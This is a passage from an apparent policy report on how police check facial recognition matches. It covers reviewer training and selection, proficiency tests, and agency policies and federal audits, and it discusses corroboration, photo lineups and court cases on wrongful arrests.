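It is less clear whether this confidence affects decisions in casework. Kramer asked people how sure they were after each pair and found no evidence that training changed how well their confidence predicted whether they were right. None of the course evaluations measured whether reviewers accept more candidates after training or whether investigators trust trained reviewers more. The more obvious danger is that an agency will decide that a training certificate makes a second reviewer unnecessary.

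Supporters of training argue that methods and skills take more than a day to develop. *Forensic Facial Comparison* calls for more and larger training programmes so that experts apply the feature list consistently. Supporters' best evidence is that examiners, who have the longest training, do better than untrained people. In an experiment described in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, examiners were no better than students when they saw each pair for two seconds, but were better when they had 30 seconds. Super-recognisers were already more accurate at two seconds. This suggests that examiners' skill comes at least partly from a slow method of comparison, which it seems others could learn.

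But agencies may have hired examiners who were already good with faces, or people with a natural talent may have sought out the job. The studies compare current examiners with other people and do not follow recruits over time to measure their improvement. *Super-recognizers sample visual information of superior computational value for facial recognition* describes face recognition ability as strongly genetic, stable over time and resistant to training. If that is right, even a good course will leave large differences in ability between the people who take it.

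Short training probably helps officers avoid misusing the software and its results, since this is mostly a matter of knowledge. There is little reason to use a general lecture on facial anatomy to improve face comparison. Training on ears and facial marks takes only a few minutes, so it is worth including despite the mixed evidence, provided that nobody treats it as a qualification.

### Choosing people who are already good

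Agencies can instead test officers' natural ability and give the work to those who score highest. UNSW's *How psychologists helped NSW Police find super-recognisers in its ranks* reports that researchers tested 1,600 members of the New South Wales police and found 38 exceptional performers, or about 2.4%. In the Berlin study described earlier, a quarter of the officers qualified as super-recognisers, but the participants were volunteers from a force of almost 18,000, and people who suspect they are good with faces are more likely to finish eight tests. The two projects also used different tests.

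The choice of test affects who appears to be good at matching faces. Scores on an easy test and a harder one correlated at only 0.45, according to *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification*. The paper also describes seven people with extraordinary ability. Three beat the control group on one face-matching test and five on another, but only two did so on both.

Berlin's own test was designed to address this problem. Its wrong answers are faces that a facial recognition algorithm had mistaken for the right person, so it favours officers who avoid the software's errors, which is what a reviewer needs to do. But Ramon and Vowels note that nobody has yet tracked the selected officers' performance at work over time. An independent trial would be useful, because Ramon helped to develop the test and advises the force.

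Selection is hardest for small departments. If 2.4% of officers are exceptional, a department of 20 has roughly a 62% chance of having none. Such a department could still give the work to its best performer or send difficult cases to a larger agency.

An agency could also ask its reviewer to look again. Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, had 113 people judge the same 80 pairs of faces three times. Averaging each person's three answers gave better results than any single attempt, because people did not always repeat their mistakes. Adelaide University's *Checking it twice* (2026) puts the improvement at around 8%, similar to the best results from training. Averaging the answers of different people worked better still, so a second look by the same person is a fallback for when no second reviewer is available.

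### Proficiency tests and certification

A proficiency test measures whether someone can do the job now, however they learned it. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes runs one every year for people who compare faces professionally. The 2018 test had 20 difficult comparisons, in which 13 pairs showed the same person and seven showed different people. Participants had two months, used their usual tools and rated each pair from −5 to +5.

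*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compares the test results of 16 examiners and 19 laboratories with those of super-recognisers and novices who took the same test for the study. Laboratories, which answered as teams, had an average AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.91 for examiners, 0.88 for super-recognisers and 0.76 for novices. Most of the novices were London police officers with no professional experience of comparing faces.

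In the European test, examiners never gave one of the two highest same-person ratings to a pair of different people, but super-recognisers sometimes did. Examiners called nearly 10% of the comparisons inconclusive, while super-recognisers almost never used that answer. A gifted reviewer who is always sure could be dangerous in police work, so people chosen for their ability probably still need to learn when to reach no conclusion. However, the study by Phillips and colleagues found no such gap in confident false matches. The European test included only seven pairs of different people, so one or two unusually close lookalikes could account for the gap there.

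Such a short test is better for comparing groups than for deciding whether one reviewer is ready for casework. A reviewer who wrongly accepts one lookalike in five would still have about a 21% chance (0.8⁷) of getting all seven different-person pairs right. To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer accepts fewer than one lookalike in 20, an agency would need the reviewer to judge 59 different-person pairs without a mistake. It could spread these pairs over a year by adding a few to each month's work. A test for reviewers should also include whole candidate lists, which the European test does not.

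Passing a test is also different from holding a professional certification. The International Association for Identification (IAI), a professional body for forensic specialists, offers no certification in facial identification, although it reports growing interest in one. In 2022, Gieselman told a conference that the association was working on a certification course for examiners. For now, a "certified" reviewer probably has a certificate from a course provider or an employer, and a defence lawyer may want to ask what the person had to do to get it.

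IAI also advises skilled practitioners to spend at least half of their working time on facial identification. This is feasible in a specialist unit but not for a detective who checks a few candidate lists a month.

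## How checks differ between large units, small departments and federal agencies

No single body in the United States decides how police check a facial recognition match. New York City has a specialist unit for this, and some states run a central service that searches on behalf of other forces. Elsewhere, a department may buy a commercial product and let one or two officers use it. So whether a second trained person reviews a possible match depends a good deal on which agency is investigating.

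Four written policies show how much the arrangements vary. The NYPD revised its policy in February 2026. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Face Recognition Policy* (February 2026) covers a State Police office that shares intelligence with other forces. Michigan State Police's *SNAP Acceptable Use Policy* sets the rules for the Statewide Network of Agency Photos (SNAP), a database that local officers can also search. The Bristol Virginia Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) is an order for a small force that began its programme in June 2025.

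| | New York | Indiana | Michigan | Bristol, Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may search | The unit's own investigators | Trained analysts at the centre | Two state units for any agency; approved users for their own agency | One lieutenant, with the deputy chief as backup |
| Required training | Software and image comparison; no hours given | Image comparison; no hours given | Use of the database; examiner training only recommended | Rules, image quality and comparison; no hours given |
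| Second look | Other investigators in the unit, then a supervisor | A peer reviewer ("should") | A trained examiner for the state unit's leads; no rule for local users | A trained peer or supervisor, "when feasible" |
| What the investigator receives | A report with the probe image and a warning, or a negative result | A lead, or a negative result without images | A lead or "no lead" message in fixed wording | Candidate images with a warning, or a negative result without images |
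| What the agency logs | The request and report, in the case file | Each search, its user and who received the result | Each search, which the user may have to justify | User, time, case number, probe image and reason |

These are the agencies' own rules, and staff may not always follow them.

### New York's specialist unit

New York detectives cannot run facial recognition searches themselves, so they send the image to the facial recognition unit with a case or complaint number. An investigator there checks that the purpose is on a permitted list, picks the best image and compares the candidates with it. The department withdraws software access from investigators who leave the unit.

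The unit normally searches only arrest and parole photographs, and its gallery leaves out photographs from arrests that a court has sealed. To search any other photographs, staff need approval from three senior officials, who must have a specific reason in that case. A smaller gallery contains fewer close lookalikes, so these limits probably prevent some false matches as well as protecting privacy.

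Peer reviewers make a real second comparison, but they know what the first investigator concluded because only possible matches reach them. The policy's description of the procedure has the detective check the candidate's background before the peer review, while its definition of a possible match puts the peer review first. Doing the peer review first is safer, because knowing about a criminal record can influence the comparison.

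If reviewers disagree, the supervisor tells staff to "continue investigation for a possible match candidate". That could mean examining the disputed candidate more closely or returning to the list for another one. Returning to the list is risky because it encourages guessing. A rule that an unresolved disagreement produces no lead would be clearer.

The detective's report contains the probe image and a warning that the match does not justify an arrest. The policy doesn't require the report to include the rejected candidates or the reviewers' reasons, which an auditor would need to judge whether the comparison was sound. Commanders and the Internal Affairs Bureau can request an audit of someone's computer activity. Such an audit can uncover an improper search, but not a reviewer's choice of the wrong face.

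### Shared services in Indiana and Michigan

A shared service gives small forces access to trained reviewers they could not employ themselves. In Indiana, other law enforcement agencies can send the fusion centre an image with their contact details and a lawful reason for the search. An analyst first searches the unedited image, and edits a copy only if necessary. If the analyst finds a likely candidate, a peer reviewer receives the original image and the analyst's findings, so this review isn't blind either.

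Indiana's order of work is better than the one New York describes. The analyst looks into the candidate's background only after the peer reviewer has agreed, then compares it with what police know about the crime. The centre can then drop a candidate who was in prison on the day of the crime without his record having influenced the face comparison. But the policy says analysts "should" submit candidates for peer review, so they could skip it when the office is busy.

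The centre also promises to remove anyone "confirmed to be innocent" from its system as soon as it finds out, but it relies on the other force to tell it. If forces did so reliably, the centre could also use their reports to tell its analysts about their mistakes.

Michigan's service is older and much larger. The state police began using facial recognition in 2001, and their database held nearly 50 million images by 2019, according to WKAR's *Michigan State Police Facial Image Database Grows* (2019). It includes driving licence and police photographs. A spokeswoman said at the time that the FBI had trained all the agency's facial examiners. Michigan State Police's *FR Frequently Asked Questions*, from the same period, says that trained examiners peer review every lead before an investigator receives it.

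Local officers can also search the database themselves for their own agency's cases, and the current policy doesn't require peer review of those searches. The policy cites FISWG and OSAC advice that only trained facial examiners should search, but it doesn't bar other users from searching. Under the policy, taking the state's course on using the database does not make someone an examiner. Two Michigan detectives with the same image could therefore get very different checks, depending on whether they send it to the state unit or search it themselves.

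Michigan controls how users report a result. Anyone who produces a lead must send it in a standard email, changing only details such as names, so the rules bar a reviewer from calling the result a "strong match". The email states that the lead is neither a positive identification nor grounds for an arrest, and advises the investigator to look into the person's identity independently before asking for a photo lineup.

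Michigan's state unit sends investigators only a report of the lead, and Indiana and Bristol withhold the images when they find no likely candidate. This stops a detective from pursuing someone the reviewer has rejected. But a detective who receives one face cannot see how many others on the list looked similar. The report could at least state how many candidates the reviewer examined and which features distinguished this one from the others.

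### Small departments and personal accounts

Police in Bristol, a city of under 20,000 people, use Clearview AI, a commercial service that searches photographs from the open web. In Biometric Update's *Virginia police dept. launches facial recognition program under strict oversight*, the chief, D. Byron Ashbrook II, said that only the lieutenant in charge of criminal investigations and, as a backup, the deputy chief could run searches. All three had taken Clearview's two-hour course and done some required reading. Ashbrook was still arranging FBI training for the lieutenant that autumn.

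On paper, Bristol's rules are at least as strict as New York's. The case file must include the list of most likely candidates, and examiners must compare those faces with the original probe image, even if they searched with an edited copy. The order bans searches with sketches, AI-generated faces or photographs of lookalikes, and requires random audits at least twice a year. An operator who breaks the policy commits a misdemeanour under state law.

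Staffing is the weak point in Bristol's checks. The second reviewer must be a trained examiner, but only three people had taken even the vendor's course when the programme began. If the deputy chief runs a search, the lieutenant, who is junior to him, would probably check it. The lieutenant runs most of the searches and also handles most of the oversight, including managing user accounts, receiving reports of errors and keeping the audit records. Bristol may bring in an independent auditor but doesn't have to.

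Dallas also uses Clearview, with far more people and training than Bristol. The Dallas Morning News (2024) reported that 15 analysts would have access and had already completed 32 hours of FBI training, compared with two hours for Bristol's vendor course. According to the Dallas Observer (2025), a detective must request a search, one analyst runs it and a second reviews the results.

Small forces that buy such a service may also face harder comparisons. *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes services that search billions of photographs. New York's specialists search only arrest and parole pictures, so an officer with two hours' training may face closer lookalikes than a full-time specialist does.

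Checks are weakest when a detective opens an account without the agency's knowledge. The detective then chooses the image, judges the candidates and acts on the result, and no one else in the agency may know about the search. Before Virginia banned police use of facial recognition in 2021, Norfolk detectives used Clearview without the mayor or most city leaders knowing, Government Technology reported. The detectives wanted the city to pay for it, but the chief refused.

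Federal agencies had the same problem. Officials at the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and the Secret Service told GAO that their headquarters had not known staff were using free trials. Vendors' records can't always reveal such use, because two of the services in the review did not count facial recognition searches.

### The 2023 review of federal agencies

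GAO examined how seven agencies in the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security used commercial and non-profit facial recognition services between October 2019 and March 2022. All seven started using these services without requiring any training in facial recognition. The six agencies that had search figures ran about 63,000 searches, or 69 a day. They ran about 60,000 of them while they had no training requirement.

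Some of the people who ran those 60,000 searches may have been trained through an optional course. The figure is also an undercount of federal use, because the FBI could not account for all its searches, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had no figures, and the review left out government-owned systems.

By April 2023, two of the agencies required training:

| Agency | Training for these services | Length |
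|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security Investigations | Required since 2021: policy, limits of the technology and use of Clearview | About 4.5 hours in two courses |
| Marshals Service | Required since February 2023: Clearview's own course, with a yearly refresher | About 4 hours |
| FBI | Recommended to some Clearview users: face comparison | 24 hours |
| CBP | None required | – |
| ATF, DEA and Secret Service | None required before they stopped using the services | – |

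The FBI's course was by far the longest and taught staff to compare features such as ears and eyes, but it was optional. Of the 196 FBI staff who had accessed Clearview, 10 had completed the course. Even if all of them had taken it, their accuracy might not have improved much, judging by the tests of professional courses described earlier.

The FBI only recommended a training course for staff in one unit, but officials told the bureau's AI Ethics Council that it was required. The council approved the unit's use of Clearview partly for that reason. In 2019, the FBI told Congress that trained examiners reviewed every facial recognition search, but officials later told GAO that this testimony covered only the bureau's Criminal Justice Information Services division, which did not use Clearview.

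Even where training is required, some staff run searches without it. Homeland Security Investigations, an arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), was supposed to give staff access only after they had finished their training. Over about a year, 15 of the 106 people who searched Clearview had not finished it. They ran 569 searches, or 21% of the total, and averaged about 38 each, compared with 23 for trained staff.

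The Marshals Service made the most useful change by cutting its active Clearview accounts from 103 to three and training all three users, who now run searches for the rest of the agency. With so few users, the agency can easily check who has had training, and each user gets more practice. The investigator on the case also no longer makes the first comparison.

GAO made ten recommendations and has closed seven of them, according to its page on their progress.

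| Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. ICE should check regularly that Homeland Security Investigations staff have completed training | Closed: it introduced account checks in June 2024, with a yearly review |
| 2. The FBI should correct what it told its ethics council and privacy unit about training | Closed: both reviewed the new policy of December 2023 |
| 3. The FBI should require training | Closed: the same policy requires training that follows FISWG guidance |
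| 4. CBP should find out how much its staff use these services | Closed: it let both services lapse and told staff to stop using them |
| 5. CBP should assess whether its staff need training | Closed: it created a required online course |
| 6. The Justice Department should meet outstanding privacy requirements | Open in January 2026, with no expected date |
| 7. The Justice Department should evaluate whether its agencies follow the privacy process | Open in January 2026, with no expected date |
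| 8. Homeland Security should meet outstanding privacy requirements | Open in July 2026 |
| 9. Homeland Security should evaluate whether its agencies follow the privacy process | Closed: it completed a review in April 2024 |
| 10. The Justice Department should plan a facial recognition policy that covers civil rights | Closed: it issued an interim policy in December 2023 |

GAO has closed all its recommendations on training, but it closed the FBI's because of a new rule, and its page gives no new count of how many FBI users have taken the course. GAO did not assess the quality of the courses because there is no national standard to judge them by. It also did not recommend a second reviewer, so an agency could carry out all ten recommendations and still let one person choose a candidate alone.

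### Searches by phone in the street

An officer who photographs someone in the street and searches on a phone usually judges the result alone and may act within minutes, so a wrong result can lead directly to a detention. A detective with a CCTV still has time to send it to a specialist, and may rule out a wrong lead by looking for other evidence before acting on it.

The comparison is easier in some ways because the picture is recent and fairly clear, and the officer can look at the person's face, ask for a name or check for a tattoo. But the experiment with passport officers described earlier showed that officers can make mistakes even with the person in front of them. An officer at a tense roadside stop, looking at a small screen, could well do worse.

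Michigan restricts when officers may search. They need the person's consent, a court order, or probable cause that the person committed an offence for which police may collect biometric data. They may also search if someone cannot identify themselves because of incapacity or death and the officer needs to identify them immediately. Michigan State Police's *Mobile Facial FAQ* bars officers from using the app on existing pictures, such as surveillance stills. Without this rule, a detective could use the app to bypass the examiners.

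The Michigan State Police audit phone searches daily and ask users to explain a random sample each month. These audits happen after the stop, so they can't protect the person who was stopped. The Perpetual Line-Up (2016), a survey of American police practice, found that trained examiners in Michigan ran desktop searches and had possible matches peer reviewed. Phone results got no peer review then, and the current policy doesn't add it.

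Bristol bans facial recognition searches on phones. Officers may take the picture with a phone, but must run the search on a laptop or tablet with a screen large enough to compare faces feature by feature. Before searching, they should try other ways of identifying the person, such as asking for identification or using a fingerprint scanner. A fingerprint is especially useful because a chance resemblance between two faces doesn't affect it.

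US immigration agents now use facial recognition on people in the street on a large scale. In 2023, officials told GAO that ICE had not used Clearview for immigration enforcement. ICE and CBP agents have since used another tool, Mobile Fortify, to scan the faces of people they encounter and search several government databases. The opinion article *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes Mobile Fortify as integral to a large operation in Minnesota earlier that year.

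ICE also plans to give local police an app that checks a person's immigration status from their face. Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that more than a thousand agencies could get it. Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026) puts the total at over 1,200 departments in 32 states and the size of the database at 250 million. Anderson (2026) reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some local forces already had access by June 2026. A small department could therefore get a powerful search tool without hiring or training any reviewers.

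London's Metropolitan Police began a trial of phone searches in November 2026. It gave the app to 100 officers for six months, Privacy International (2026) reported. Officers can compare a person's face with about one million custody photographs, according to CaraComp, and must explain why but do not need consent. Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group, objects to scanning people without their agreement. A rule like Michigan's would reduce the number of innocent people whom officers search, and with it the number of false matches, although consent wouldn't make the match more accurate.

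The risk of a false match depends heavily on the size of the database. Suppose the software wrongly accepts one in every 100 million comparisons between different people. If officers search a million photographs for people who are not among them, they will get about one false candidate in every 100 searches. With 250 million photographs, they will average two or three per search. The actual thresholds may be much stricter, but a threshold that suits the London trial would be far too loose for a database of the size ICE plans to use.

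An officer with an uncertain result could send both pictures to a trained reviewer. This would restore the missing check, but it would lengthen the stop and require a reviewer to be on duty. If none is available, it would be safer to treat the result as a reason to ask more questions than as grounds to detain someone.

### How money and caseload shape the checks

Most small departments do not use facial recognition, so they have no matches to check. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) surveyed the state's local and campus police. Of the 154 departments with usable answers, 151 had not used facial recognition in 2023 or 2024, and 132 of those had never considered it. When asked why, 67 of the 132 cited money, 57 had never thought of it and 37 lacked staff. Difficulty with the state's policy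 or its reporting requirements came up in only eight answers, so strict rules do not seem to be the main obstacle.

Training takes more time per search in a department with few cases. If a small force runs 50 searches a year and gives two officers the 32 hours of training that Dallas analysts each receive, the training takes 64 hours, or about 77 minutes per search in the first year. For a state unit that trains ten people to the same level and runs 5,000 searches a year, the figure is less than four minutes. Second reviews would take the small force much less time than training. At ten minutes each, 50 reviews would take just over eight hours a year.

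The two officers would also get little practice, with about one search a week between them. That would be too few for the department to estimate how often they were wrong. A shared unit could collect enough test results to find its weaker reviewers.

These are reasons to expect better decisions from larger units, but none of the studies described so far compares error rates by agency size. The closest evidence is that professional teams have done better than individual examiners in tests. Those teams came from laboratories and other specialist groups and may have been unusually good. Virginia's legislature had asked for an analysis of training, second examiners and accuracy across demographic groups, but the state had nothing to analyse because no department had reported any searches. Of the three departments that said in the survey they had used the technology, two had withheld their data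 to protect investigations and one had not known it had to report.

A small force can still copy safeguards from other agencies, most easily their written policies. Virginia State Police's *State Police Model Facial Recognition Technology Policy* (2025) has blanks for a department's name, and Bristol's order follows much of its wording. A force could also adopt Michigan's fixed email or restrict access to a few people, as the Marshals Service did. Detroit's facial recognition policy requires written approval from two commanders before an arrest based on a lead. This needs no specialist staff, but in a very small department one of those commanders might have run the search.

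A second reviewer is harder to borrow, but more valuable. Two neighbouring departments could each train one officer and check each other's searches. To keep the review blind, each would send the original image and the full candidate list without revealing whom it had picked. The second reviewer would have no stake in the case and would not outrank the first. The departments would need a secure way to share images and an agreement on what to do when the reviewers disagree.

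If a state has a good central unit in operation, sending it the whole search is simpler. Section 52-4.5 of the Code of Virginia requires the state police to have a procedure for helping local forces with facial recognition, but the state police stopped using their software in March 2024 and had not replaced it a year later. Virginia State Police's *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2026) records no searches.

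## What must support a match before an arrest

American police policies generally treat a match only as an investigative lead. An arrest requires probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime, and the investigator must find those grounds in evidence other than the match.

A rule against arresting someone on a match alone leaves open whether the match can count alongside other evidence. In July 2024, a subcommittee of the US government's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) could not agree on this. Its members included an assistant chief of the Miami police, an executive at a facial recognition company and a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The subcommittee's draft, *Discussing a Framework for the Responsible Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), sets out three options. The strictest gives a match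 no weight, so police must establish probable cause without it. Another treats a match like an anonymous tip, which cannot justify an arrest alone but can add to other evidence. The last gives a match no weight unless independent field tests have shown that the software performs consistently in similar conditions.

The choice matters most when the other evidence is weak. Suppose a candidate lives near a robbed shop and owns a grey jacket like the robber's. Hundreds of people might fit that description, so without the match police would be far from probable cause. Under the anonymous-tip option, they could argue that the address, the jacket and the match together establish it.

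The strict option gives a match no weight, even though police would not search if the results carried no information. It spares officers from having to guess a match's value, which they could easily put far too high because police rarely know how likely the offender was to be in the gallery. The draft adds that police should still tell judges about the search when they apply for a warrant.

### What counts as corroboration

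New evidence does little to support a match if police would be almost as likely to find it when the candidate is an innocent person who looks like the offender as when the candidate is the offender.

| Evidence | Most useful when | Least useful when |
|---|---|---|
| Phone or number-plate records | They place the candidate at the scene, far from where he usually goes | He lives or works nearby |
| Fingerprint or DNA | It comes from something only the offender is likely to have touched | It comes from a shop door or public counter |
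| Height | It clearly differs from the offender's, which rules the candidate out | It agrees, as it would for many people |
| Tattoo on the hand or arm | The footage shows the same design in the same place | The footage shows only a dark patch |
| Clothing | The candidate owns an unusual item with the same damage | He owns a plain black hoodie |

A tattoo on the face should not count as separate evidence, because the reviewer may already have counted it in the comparison. Police also need the evidence before the arrest. A stolen phone found in the candidate's pocket during the arrest is strong evidence against him, but it can't be the reason for arresting him.

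An alibi check can clear a candidate, since a work rota and a colleague's statement may show that he was elsewhere. The lack of an alibi is weak evidence against him, because many innocent people spend the evening at home alone and cannot remember it months later.

A criminal record is also weak support for a match. If the search uses a gallery of custody photographs, police have already detained every candidate at least once, so an earlier arrest hardly distinguishes the right person from the wrong ones. A conviction for a very similar crime is somewhat more informative, but it should not replace evidence about the crime under investigation.

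A correct match identifies only the person in the picture, and police still have to show that they committed the crime. That link was uncertain in *State v. Tolbert*, an Ohio case about a killing on a Cleveland street in February 2024. According to the ACLU of Ohio, police took footage from a nearby convenience store that showed someone who fit the suspect's description, and a state intelligence group searched the image with Clearview. Without other evidence, a match would have shown only who had been in the store.

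Investigators also have to give weight to checks that fail to support the match. Florida police suspected Robert Dillon, of Fort Myers, of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach. The ACLU of Florida, which represents him in a lawsuit, says he lived five hours away and told police he had never been to the town. A search of number-plate camera records found no sign of his car near the restaurant. This gave police no reason to believe the match, although it did not prove his innocence, because cameras cover only some roads and he could have travelled another way. Police had months to look for stronger evidence: *AI Facial Recognition Technology Under Scrutiny in Florida Lawsuit* reports that deputies arrested him eight months after an investigator first phoned him.

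### Checks that only repeat the resemblance

An officer does not corroborate a match by looking at the two photographs again and still seeing a likeness, because the software returned the candidate on the basis of that likeness. A second trained review is worth doing because it may catch a mistake, but the reviewer's agreement doesn't connect the candidate to the crime.

A search for newer pictures of the candidate has the same problem. A recent photograph on social media could show a difference that rules him out, but if he still looks like the offender, an innocent lookalike probably would too. Running the probe through a second company's software has a similar weakness, although two algorithms may not make all the same mistakes.

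People recognise familiar faces far more reliably than strangers' faces, so someone who knows the candidate well is better able to judge a match. A probation officer who names the candidate from the still without prompting adds evidence about who is in the picture. The identification is weaker evidence if the investigator supplies the name first.

### Why a photo lineup is weak support

American police often follow a match with a photo lineup. They show a witness the suspect's photograph among photographs of people they know to be innocent, called fillers. If the witness picks the suspect, the case seems to have two independent pieces of evidence: the facial recognition match and the witness's identification.

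A witness's identification is not independent of the facial recognition match, because both depend on how much the suspect looks like the offender. An honest witness with a fairly good memory may therefore pick an innocent lookalike for the same reason the software did.

The value of the witness's choice depends on how often witnesses would pick a guilty suspect compared with an innocent one:

odds of guilt after the pick = odds before × (chance of picking a guilty suspect ÷ chance of picking an innocent one)

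Suppose the odds of guilt before the lineup are 1 to 4, a 20% probability, and a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. An ordinary innocent suspect might be a man who had argued with the victim but does not look much like the offender. If a witness picks such a man 10% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds of guilt by 60 ÷ 10, or 6. The odds rise to 6 to 4, a 60% probability.

If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom a witness would pick 40% of the time, the pick multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.5. The odds rise from 1 to 4 to 1.5 to 4, which is a 27% probability of guilt. The table shows the results for other figures, all invented for illustration.

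| Chance that the witness picks the suspect if he is innocent | Value of the pick | Probability of guilt, starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 to 1 | 60% | 86% |
| 20% | 3 to 1 | 43% | 75% |
| 40% | 1.5 to 1 | 27% | 60% |
| 60% | 1 to 1 | 20% | 50% |

In the lookalike case, an officer who assumes the pick is worth 6 to 1 will think the suspect is probably guilty when he is probably innocent. Even independent picks by two witnesses, at 1.5 to 1 each, would raise the probability of guilt from 20% to only 36%, and two witnesses looking at the same lookalike are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

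If the officer who shows the photographs doesn't know which one is the suspect, he can't give hints, but an innocent suspect can still stand out because he looks more like the offender than the fillers do. Choosing fillers who resemble the offender as closely as the suspect does would help more, although it would also make a guilty suspect harder to pick. Police could find close lookalikes on the software's own candidate list, but they would first have to rule out the possibility that one of them is the real offender.

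Police sometimes show a lineup to someone who did not witness the crime and so cannot identify the suspect from memory. Before Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020, for example, the person who picked his photograph had seen only the security footage, so the pick was another comparison of images, made by someone with no training in comparing them.

NAIAC's subcommittee considered barring lineups unless police already had independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime, but it was still discussing the idea when it wrote the draft. Such a rule seems to make sense given the last column of the table, where picking the lookalike adds only ten percentage points if other evidence has already brought the probability to 50%. Most of the probability then comes from the other evidence, so police should find that evidence first.

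### The Detroit settlement

Detroit accepted a rule of this kind in June 2024, when it settled Williams's lawsuit over his wrongful arrest. Police there may no longer arrest someone based solely on a match, or on a match and a lineup that directly followed it. They also need independent and reliable evidence linking a person to the crime before putting that person in a lineup. The settlement requires training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour. The department must also review every case since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

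The restriction on lineups is the most important change. Detroit's policy had barred arrests based on a match alone since 2019, but an officer could claim to have met that rule if a witness also picked the matched person from a lineup. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a robbery and carjacking she had not committed. The victim had picked her photograph from a lineup after a facial recognition search.

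Searches have since fallen sharply. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports 136 in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. Only one of the nine produced a lead. A member of the city's police oversight board welcomed the low number and said the technology should be a last resort.

Biometric Update attributes part of the fall to the settlement, which is plausible because a detective has less reason to request a search if a match no longer leads straight to a lineup. But searches were already falling before 2024, and Woodruff's lawsuit had drawn attention to the department the year before the settlement. The figures don't measure how many crimes police failed to solve because they searched less. Detroit had only one lead in all of 2025, so it has had very few chances to test the new rules on arrests and lineups.

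### The Kentucky ruling

A settlement binds only the parties to it, but in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky considered what the US Constitution requires to support a match before an arrest, in *Osorio v. Kilmer*. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, was investigating an attempt to cash a fraudulent cheque. A facial recognition match led to the arrest and jailing of Alain Vizcay Osorio. Osorio lived in Nebraska, according to CaraComp. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He is suing for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

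Kilmer denied wrongdoing and asked the court to dismiss the case. He argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law, as a plaintiff must to overcome qualified immunity, a legal protection for officials. Judge S. Chad Meredith refused, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime.

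The judge also considered what Kilmer had told the court that issued the arrest warrant. He found "good reason" to think that court would have refused the warrant if the detective had "painted a full picture" of how he came to suspect Osorio. A warrant may therefore not protect an officer who leaves out how weak the identification was. This could affect more cases than the statement about AI, since a judge who sees only a suspect's name and a confident account of the crime cannot ask what supports the match. In the Cleveland case, the ACLU of Ohio also argues that police improperly hid their reliance on facial recognition when they applied for a search warrant. *Suspecting with Data* (Fan, 2025) argues more generally that debate about such searches has focused too much on privacy under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and arrests, and too little on rules of evidence that could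 prevent mistaken arrests.

The ruling's reach is limited. When judges decide whether to dismiss a case at this stage, they generally assume that the plaintiff's account is true, so nobody has yet proved that Kilmer relied on the match alone. Other federal judges may find the ruling persuasive but do not have to follow it. It also concerns a match with no corroboration, and the reported passages do not specify how much corroboration would have been enough. A detective with a match and a lineup pick could still argue that his case was different.

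Qualified immunity depends on whether an officer broke clearly established law, and a department's policy is not law. CaraComp therefore probably goes too far in claiming that a detective can now lose this protection by breaking the department's own rules. Still, Kilmer's alleged conduct is harder to defend because Florence's policy treated matches only as leads.

### Whether warnings prevent misuse

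Police argue that labelling every result as a lead, as New York and Michigan do, can prevent such arrests. CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports a similar defence, that the technology is fine for generating leads and that most departments already require corroboration. The ACLU says that warnings do not prevent wrongful arrests. In Dillon's case, the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) accuses police of letting software "stand in for an investigation".

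Warnings probably do some good. An officer who has never used the technology may not know that the top candidate is often wrong, and a sentence on the report is an easy way to tell him. By April 2026, the ACLU had listed only 14 people known to have been wrongly arrested by US police after a match, few compared with the number of searches. But many mistaken arrests may never come to light, and nobody knows how often a warning has prevented one.

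The known cases support the ACLU's position. Detroit had its lead-only policy for more than three years before the Woodruff arrest, and Florence had one too, according to Osorio's complaint. In Reno, Nevada, an officer who had arrested the wrong man admitted under oath in January 2026 that such an arrest required corroboration and that he had none, according to the complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. His admission suggests that the rule was not hard to understand, though it does not prove that he knew it at the time. CaraComp also cites research on eight wrongful arrests in which police skipped at least one basic step, such as checking an alibi.

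These cases became known because something went wrong, so although they show that a warning is not enough, they can't show that warnings never work. A rule in a policy manual is also easier to forget than a warning on the result itself. The experiments described earlier are slightly better evidence, and in them, telling people to ignore the software's labels or percentages had no clear benefit. But those people were comparing faces, and an investigator deciding whether to arrest someone has more time and can gather other evidence.

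A fair test would compare arrests in departments that changed only the wording of their reports with arrests in similar departments that kept the old wording. Auditors could read the case files and count how often officers had independent evidence before an arrest. Until then, it would be unwise for a department to rely on a warning where it could require action instead. It could require officers to write down the evidence that does not depend on the face, and let a supervisor outside the case refuse the arrest if they list none. The supervisor would need to know that a witness picking the suspect from a lineup does not count, because that identification also depends on the face.

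## Wrongful arrests and the checks that failed

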